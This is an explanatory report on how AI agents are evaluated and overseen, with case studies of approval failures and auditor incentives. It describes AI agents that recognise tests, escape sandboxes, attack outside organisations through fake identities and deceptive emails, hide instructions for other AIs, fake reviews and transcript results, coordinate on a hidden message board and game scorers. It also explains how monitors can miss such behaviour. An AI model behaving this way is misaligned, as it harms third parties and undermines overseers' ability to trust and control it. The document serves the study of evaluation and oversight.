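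Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and never exceeds its permissions in those. An assessor would see violations in 0.5% of tests. Running 100,000 tests would make that estimate precise, but it would still be ten times too low. Recognising a test can also raise the violation rate, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks it would avoid in real work. AISI's 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low.

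Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that people are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them.

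This makes good results hard to interpret, since fewer violations could mean that a model has improved or that it has become better at hiding them. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour and would probably notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

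More access might help the assessor decide. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the question, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from better access, but its warning also casts doubt on its own results. Even with such access, someone would have to show that methods that use it can detect a model hiding its behaviour.

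### Harm caused by testing

A test can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, AISI was testing AI agents' ability to break into simulated networks. According to OpenAI, AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the safeguards that block hacking. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but didn't specify how they could use the open internet.

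Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions in which the models tried to compromise real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there. In one case described by the programmer Simon Willison, an agent hid instructions for other AI systems in a change it proposed to a project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the change. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Willison was not at all surprised by the result, since the agents had internet access and safeguards were missing.

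Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's cybersecurity evaluations. The third-party testing environment should have been isolated, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

These incidents are a good reason to keep testing dangerous agents, and to do it in sealed environments. Without these evaluations, the same behaviour might have appeared first in a customer's office. But an agent that can reach only a few invented websites has more clues that it is in a test. AISI kept its September test of Astra inside a simulation and touched no live systems, which left doubt about whether Astra knew the environment was simulated. At the moment, it is hard to make a test both more realistic and more secure.

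### What a test can refute

Disproving a safety claim can take far fewer trials than proving it. Suppose a supplier claims that its agent makes a dangerous mistake at most once in 10 million tasks. Proving this takes 30 million trials without such a mistake. But if an assessor runs 1,000 trials and sees one, the claim is almost certainly false, because an agent that met the claim would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake during the test.

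AISI's test of Astra is an example. Nobody knows how often Astra would leave its authorised scope in ordinary use, but after September no one could honestly claim that an instruction to stay in scope was enough to keep it there. Simulation awareness weakens that finding less than it would have weakened a finding that Astra stayed in scope. Astra might behave better outside the simulation, but a developer who relied on that would have to explain why it would.

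Many useful claims also allow far more errors than 1 in 10 million. The retailer's promise of no more than 300 wrong refunds a week allows an error rate of 3.75%. If an assessor checks a random sample of 400 refunds and finds eight errors or fewer, the 95% upper bound is below 3.75%, and the retailer has decent evidence for its claim. Fraudsters may adapt, so the retailer would have to repeat the check, but each one takes a few days' work. The sceptics are right about rare, disastrous failures and about any behaviour that an agent might change when it notices a test, but they go too far if they say that nobody can verify anything about an agent.

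Some findings still seem solid. Mallen told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, said evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. He may be right, but partly because the other evidence is weak.

An assessor could address part of the sceptics' complaint by issuing a more honest certificate, stating that the assessor saw no violations in 12 runs, that the true violation rate could be as high as 22%, and that the model may have recognised the test. Few people would remove their clerks after reading such a certificate, and few suppliers would want to use it in their marketing.

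### Limits, reversible steps and monitoring

A business can limit the damage an agent does even if nobody can prove that the agent behaves well. The retailer's agent pays about 8,000 small refunds a week at an average of $30, or roughly $34,000 a day. The retailer could program its payment system to refuse any refund above $100 and to stop paying once the day's total reaches $50,000. Even if the agent then misjudged every request, the retailer would lose at most $50,000 before someone checked.

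The retailer then depends on a short program instead of an AI model, and functional safety engineers have decades of experience with such programs. But the limit works only if the agent can't change or avoid it. OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox, and AISI's December test shows that newer models can take control of a hardened network, at least one without human defenders. So someone has to test the limit by attacking it with a capable agent before the retailer relies on it. This is a small job if the agent can only send requests to the payment system, but a very large one if it can run commands on the company's servers.

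Reversible steps also reduce the need for proof. The retailer could hold each refund for two days, and an agent that deletes files could move them to a folder that keeps them for a month. An assessor can test both safeguards directly by cancelling some payments and restoring some files. But some actions can't be fully undone. AISI could ask GitHub to remove the fake accounts' messages, but that wouldn't undo their effect on people who had already read them. And a two-day delay helps only if someone notices the mistake within two days.

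That requires monitoring. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that evaluation should continue while a system is in use, because static tests and short trials reveal little about how it performs in the world. At the retailer, this could mean checking a random sample each week. For agents that take thousands of steps an hour, the monitor usually has to be another AI system.

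Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in a million tasks. But the monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent, especially if both use similar models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a million tests on 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli later pointed out that confirming independence for very reliable systems would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. For this agent and monitor, that means about three million trials.

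Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning have another weakness, since the reasoning may not reveal what the agent is doing. OpenAI says in its documentation for Astra that it is investigating a trend that could make its models harder to monitor this way, and that auditors will need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. AISI thinks both sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve.

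The sceptics' safeguards also need an assessor. The retailer's finance department could check the daily payment limit in an afternoon. The supplier's monitor is much harder to check. AISI already has a team that looks for weaknesses in frontier AI companies' internal monitors by attacking them. Such a team can replay earlier incidents to see whether the monitor catches them. To assess a new model fully, it would also have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. AISI calls this an urgent and open technical question.

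## What approving bodies missed in four investigated cases

Approving bodies would seldom need an assessor if they could spot an unsafe change from the file they receive. Investigators have reconstructed what the approvers knew before four serious failures. A new type of airliner crashed twice, a military aircraft caught fire, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian, and AI agents broke into another company's computers. Only in the military aircraft case had an outside firm been hired as an independent adviser, and that firm also missed the danger.

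### Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that can push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS reacted to a false sensor reading and pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

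In Boeing's first design, MCAS worked only in sharp turns at high speed, needed readings from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let a single sensor trigger MCAS. If that sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS would start again after the pilots had corrected it, so two activations could add up to 5 degrees. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2021), later put the single sensor and the repeated commands first on its list of safety issues.

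The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents describing the higher limit. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the limit, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The same month Boeing made MCAS more powerful, one of its senior pilots asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

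Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work under Organization Designation Authorization, a scheme in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's staff check compliance on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined this arrangement. The panel's main conclusion about MCAS was that the FAA knew too little about the function to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who held FAA authority.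 In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they had felt such pressure.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The certification work assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had not shared the simulator result with the FAA.

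An assessor could probably have exposed the problem within days by feeding a false sensor reading to the 2016 version of MCAS in a simulator, with ordinary airline pilots at the controls. But AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification.

Engineers at Boeing and the FAA did examine and test the MAX, but they worked on separate parts of it, and some had an outdated description of MCAS. They were also mainly checking whether the aircraft complied with regulations. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the regulations, and they may be right. The technical review panel warned that complex systems can interact in ways that no rule anticipates, so an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

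Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical control or alter the flight path without a crew command, and must report later changes that make that account outdated. If this rule had existed in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the higher limit. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees can face fines. The FAA can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

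The Act left much of the work with manufacturers' employees, whereas NASA gave technical decisions to separate authorities after the Columbia accident. An expert panel created under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities to retaliate against delegated staff. The disclosure rule is probably the more useful part of the reform, because even an engineer who doesn't fear retaliation can't assess an undisclosed change.

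### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct.

The changes behind the accident were physical and did not involve autonomy. Engineers extended the hot-air system in 1979. They added mid-air refuelling in a hurry for the Falklands War in 1982 and made it permanent in 1989. Each modification made sense to the people who approved it, but together they allowed escaping fuel to reach a source of ignition.

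The Ministry of Defence had a chance to notice this between 2001 and 2005, when it commissioned a safety case for the whole fleet. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team approved it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The arrangement was good in principle, because QinetiQ worked for the ministry and had no part in preparing the safety case.

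Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. At a 2004 handover meeting, BAE Systems presented the work as finished, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately not told the ministry how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

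QinetiQ should have caught this. According to Haddon-Cave, the firm never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the handover meeting, and asked no intelligent questions there. It didn't check whether BAE Systems had dealt with the risks properly or had included evidence for the safeguards it relied on. QinetiQ then supported the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's project team also signed off on the work, having left the task to a fairly junior member with little supervision.

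QinetiQ's support may even have made the ministry's team less careful. Counting the open hazards would have shown that the work was unfinished. Finding the fire risk would have taken more skill, but Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have identified it and prevented the loss of XV230.

Because QinetiQ was a separate organisation, it would have scored highly for independence under the engineers' standards without reading a single report. Some facts about the depth of an assessment are easy to ask for, such as which documents the assessor read, what they inspected and which claims they rejected. QinetiQ's answers would have been embarrassing enough to stop the approval.

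Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also recommended an independent regulator for military flying, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout the city. Until then, Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city. The vote let the same cars carry paying passengers on busier streets and at busier times, but it didn't change their software.

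California divides responsibility for driverless taxis between two bodies. The utilities commission regulates them as a passenger service, like limousines, while the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they may drive on public roads. The commission therefore looked at passenger safety plans, company data and objections from the city. The fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way. The commissioners could reasonably assume that the DMV had dealt with how the cars drove.

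The DMV, though, relied heavily on the manufacturer. To get a permit, Cruise had to describe its testing and certify that, based on those tests, it was satisfied the cars were safe for public roads. State rules didn't require an outside assessor to examine the software. The body that approved the service had therefore relied partly on a DMV approval that was itself based largely on Cruise's assurances.

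On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, as its designers had intended after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired afterwards, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. One camera had a view of the woman's legs throughout, but the software failed to track them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that something was wrong and stayed put.

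An assessor could have found this fault by asking what the car does after a crash and how it determines that moving is safe, and then testing it with a dummy under the car. More miles of ordinary driving would have been a poor way to find it, since few collisions leave a person under a car. An assessor might not have thought of this, but a rule that makes a car move after hitting something is an obvious thing to check.

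Cruise also failed to tell regulators what had happened. More than 100 of its employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the second movement from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

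Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a more sympathetic account in January 2024. Its lawyers found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that poor internet connections had probably frozen or obscured it. The staff didn't mention the dragging aloud because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. The lawyers blamed bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

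Whichever account is right, the regulators relied on a video call with the company to learn what its car had done. An assessor with direct access to the car's records would have known within hours, even if the video connection was poor.

### OpenAI's restarted hacking tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking and put the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them away from each other and off the internet. Many of the agents exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied software packages, and some used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.

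The relevant approval came a few days earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of the package server. The staff took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the password the agents had been using and blocked the route they had taken. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and by the end of the day they had a new message board.

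OpenAI's staff had fixed the fault they knew about, but the agents found another. In system assessment terms, the repair might well have passed verification, because it closed the old route. Validation would have required asking whether closing one route was enough when the agents had spent weeks looking for a way out.

People at OpenAI had the information they needed to ask that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alarm traced the activity to the same hacking test and an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI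 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the episode as several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI was also slow to notice the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after another alarm.

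An assessor reviewing the restart could have asked for earlier alarms involving the same test and found the one from 27 June. The assessor might then have asked for a restart with only a few hundred agents and read their logs for two days. This would probably have been enough, given how quickly the agents got out. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it had studied the incident.

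After the break-in, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check what the agents had done on its network. In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that two other outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour.

### What METR's investigators added

METR published the outside investigators' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 91 and 37 pages. The two reports cover different things and reach different conclusions on some points.

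| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From the first warnings in spring to the response in late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Why the agents attacked | Mainly to find answers to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No attempt that OpenAI saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use | At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, all in small tests |
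| Causes in training | Cheating and probing of the surroundings became more common during training | Outside its scope |
| Whether safeguards would have helped | Normal product settings can cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold | Outside its scope |
| Earlier warnings and response | Describes them, with a review still under way | Outside its scope |

METR added figures on how widely the agents cooperated. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. A body that approved a plan for one agent would therefore have learned little about what a thousand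 of them would do together.

The difference over motive affects which remedy would work. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents mostly wanted answers, but would do much less if they mostly wanted to fool the scorer. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents already had what they thought was the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's shorter summary also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance.

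The disagreement about records is more serious for assessors, who depend on records. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts, and these results were obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI's statement could still be true if its graders and monitors use different logs. But METR thinks a grader checking how an agent got its answer would have used transcripts like the ones METR examined. Its investigators also couldn't rule out subtler tampering they had missed.

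The investigators had much better access than outside evaluators usually get. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and saw about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The visit was originally planned for two days, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

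Without those return visits, their account would have been worse. For example, a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others, but until the third visit they thought it referred to a phase of a project.

Six days was still very little time to read so much material. If each transcript contained only a million tokens (about 750,000 words), one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all, and many were longer. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. In one case it described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was malicious. METR acknowledges that the model could have lied in its analysis without the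 investigators noticing.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. The investigators couldn't run the main research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. But it also admits that some decisions about wording and redaction were influenced by its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

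A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have, with legislation to require it after serious incidents. METR, however, thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent. Both views have merit, because OpenAI did more than the law required but kept control over what the outsiders could study.

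The outsiders were not allowed to assess how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, or whether its planned remedies would work. So the best evidence about why OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July comes from OpenAI itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine the causes in training and the developer's planned fixes, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

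### What can be learned from failures

These four cases are well documented because they ended badly, so they can't show how often approval works. The system that approved the 737 MAX also approved many safe aircraft. The panel that criticised the MAX's certification noted that US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than 10 years, and that airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. An investigator who started with the safe aircraft would probably have found that manufacturers' staff did much of the certification work on those too, and might have concluded that delegation works well.

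Hindsight also makes the missing facts look easier to find than they were. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records and knew which function to search for. In 2016 the slow reaction in the simulator was one of a great many test results, and an assessor with two weeks might have missed it. An assessor might also have missed the alarm at OpenAI on 27 June if the security team receives dozens of alarms a week.

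The cases are strong evidence against the claim that proper approval shows a change is safe. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and the Boeing 737 MAX may be the clearest, because its approval may have complied with the rules.

The cases are weaker evidence for outside assessors, because the Nimrod had one, and at Boeing, Cruise and OpenAI, people inside the company already knew about the slow pilot, the pull-over manoeuvre or the message board. Requiring them to tell whoever approves the change might have helped as much as an outside assessor and would have cost far less. However, people can only report a danger they recognise, and the OpenAI staff who investigated the June alarm saw no need to stop the test.

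A fairer study would start with approvals instead of accidents. An independent team could check a random sample of 200 approved changes without knowing how each had turned out. If the team judged six unsafe, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals would be 3%, with a likely range of about 1% to 6%. The team would also have to check changes that the approving body had refused, because a dangerous change that never went ahead leaves no accident to investigate.

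## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the assessor

METR took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI still set the terms. In most industries, the company being assessed picks and pays the assessor. Critics expect such assessors to be lenient with their clients. Others think an assessor's need for a good reputation keeps it honest.

The choice of assessor can bias the result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose the retailer has promised that its agent will send fewer than 300 refunds a week to the wrong people, and the true figure is 320. Five assessors treat doubtful refunds differently and would report 240, 280, 320, 360 and 400. Their average is correct, but a retailer that asks around first can hire the most lenient one, and its agent will pass. If somebody else draws the assessor by lot, the agent has a two in five chance of passing. The lottery removes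 the favouritism, though it doesn't make any assessor more accurate.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they and the regulator changed this arrangement for about half the plants.

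The sample was all 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to hire a private auditor. Most were textile factories. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
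- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The auditors reported that 93% of these plants kept soot and dust from their boilers within the legal limit, but when the colleges took the same measurements, 59% of the readings were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, and many of these were just below it,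 where they would attract little attention.

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant the researchers assigned to it than at a plant that hired it, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

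The plants also polluted less, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless its pollution was far above the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plant managers expected the regulator to act on them, which fits Bogen's complaint that outside testing of AI achieves little on its own.

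### Choice, payment and re-checks

The experiment can't show which part of the new arrangement worked, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. There are some clues about the effects of accuracy pay and re-checks. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second year, and auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old arrangement. But the data can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool and the higher fee.

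Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. A fixed fee does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor may still take a bribe if nobody ever repeats the readings. Gujarat therefore doesn't prove that a central fund would by itself make AI assessors honest, since the fund there was combined with other measures, including surprise re-checks.

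A laboratory experiment comes closer to testing the choice of auditor by itself. In *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) had participants play managers, investors and auditors in a small artificial market. Auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when investors could hire and fire them than when managers could. The participants played for small sums and had no careers to protect, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real audits. But the effect was in the expected direction, which suggests that who chooses the auditor matters even without re-checks.

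In the AI market, the supplier's customers are the closest equivalent to those investors. The retailer and the other customers could share the cost of an assessor, but each would rather let the others pay, and the supplier could refuse to give their assessor access.

Competition between assessors can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. State rules restricted price competition, so leniency was one of the few ways stations could compete. The study wasn't an experiment, and areas with many stations may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the same problem could arise in AI.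 Nearly everyone agrees that the field needs more assessors, but if developers choose their own, each new assessor gives them another chance to find a lenient one.

### A market with six clients

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, and New York had thousands of stations and millions of drivers. Only six companies signed the White House accord. A station that fails a car risks losing one customer among thousands, but an evaluator that loses one of those six companies as a client may lose a sixth of its market. Each client should therefore be able to put much more pressure on an evaluator in AI.

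Who hires the auditor may matter less in a concentrated market, where Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations. But they doubt that this is enough, because credit-rating agencies had famous names and very few competitors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds could still in effect shop for the rating they wanted, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

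Credit rating is the least encouraging of these markets and also looks the most like AI assessment, since in both a few assessors deal repeatedly with large clients who would be hard to replace.

The re-checks are harder to copy than the assignment. A chimney reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it ten days later with the same equipment. Deciding whether an AI system's safeguards are adequate takes judgement, and the safeguards may have changed by the time a second team arrives. Some parts of an AI assessment would still suit re-checks well, because the developer could keep a copy of the tested model and a second team could rerun a random 20% of the tests on it. If the first assessor had invented ten results, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Rerunning tests would catch invented results, but it would not show that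 the assessor had chosen never to run a difficult test.

### A certifier that gave notice of its visits

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold dangerous breast implants for years despite having an outside certifier. It filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. EU law required a notified body to certify the company's quality system, and PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

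According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The court ruled that EU law at the time imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine records or test devices, although a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to act on it. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

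The PIP case is a weaker argument against letting companies choose their assessors than it first appears. Nothing in the judgment suggests that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its fee. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, which followed a routine that was easy to evade. An assessor drawn by lot and paid from a central fund would probably have missed the silicone too if it had followed the same routine. Surprise visits, checks of purchase records or tests of implants from a hospital's stock might have exposed it. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

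An AI developer could deceive an assessor in the same way by submitting one version of a model and selling another. To detect this, the assessor could buy access as an ordinary customer, run some of the same tests without warning and compare the results.

### Who pays the assessors of AI

Some evaluators refuse developers' money to try to avoid the conflict of interest. METR gets most of its money from donations, including grants from foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Other assessors sell their services. Apollo Research tests models as a business, and security firms such as Irregular work for the developers whose models they test.

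Relying on donations to fund assessors has drawbacks. Barnes, who founded METR, writes that its staff need to understand frontier safety research in detail, so METR has to compete with AI companies to hire them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

METR does accept free credits for using the companies' models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, which is within the price range that Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR can't pay salaries with these credits, and the investigators needed them to read the transcripts. But losing free access on this scale would be expensive for an evaluator that depends on it.

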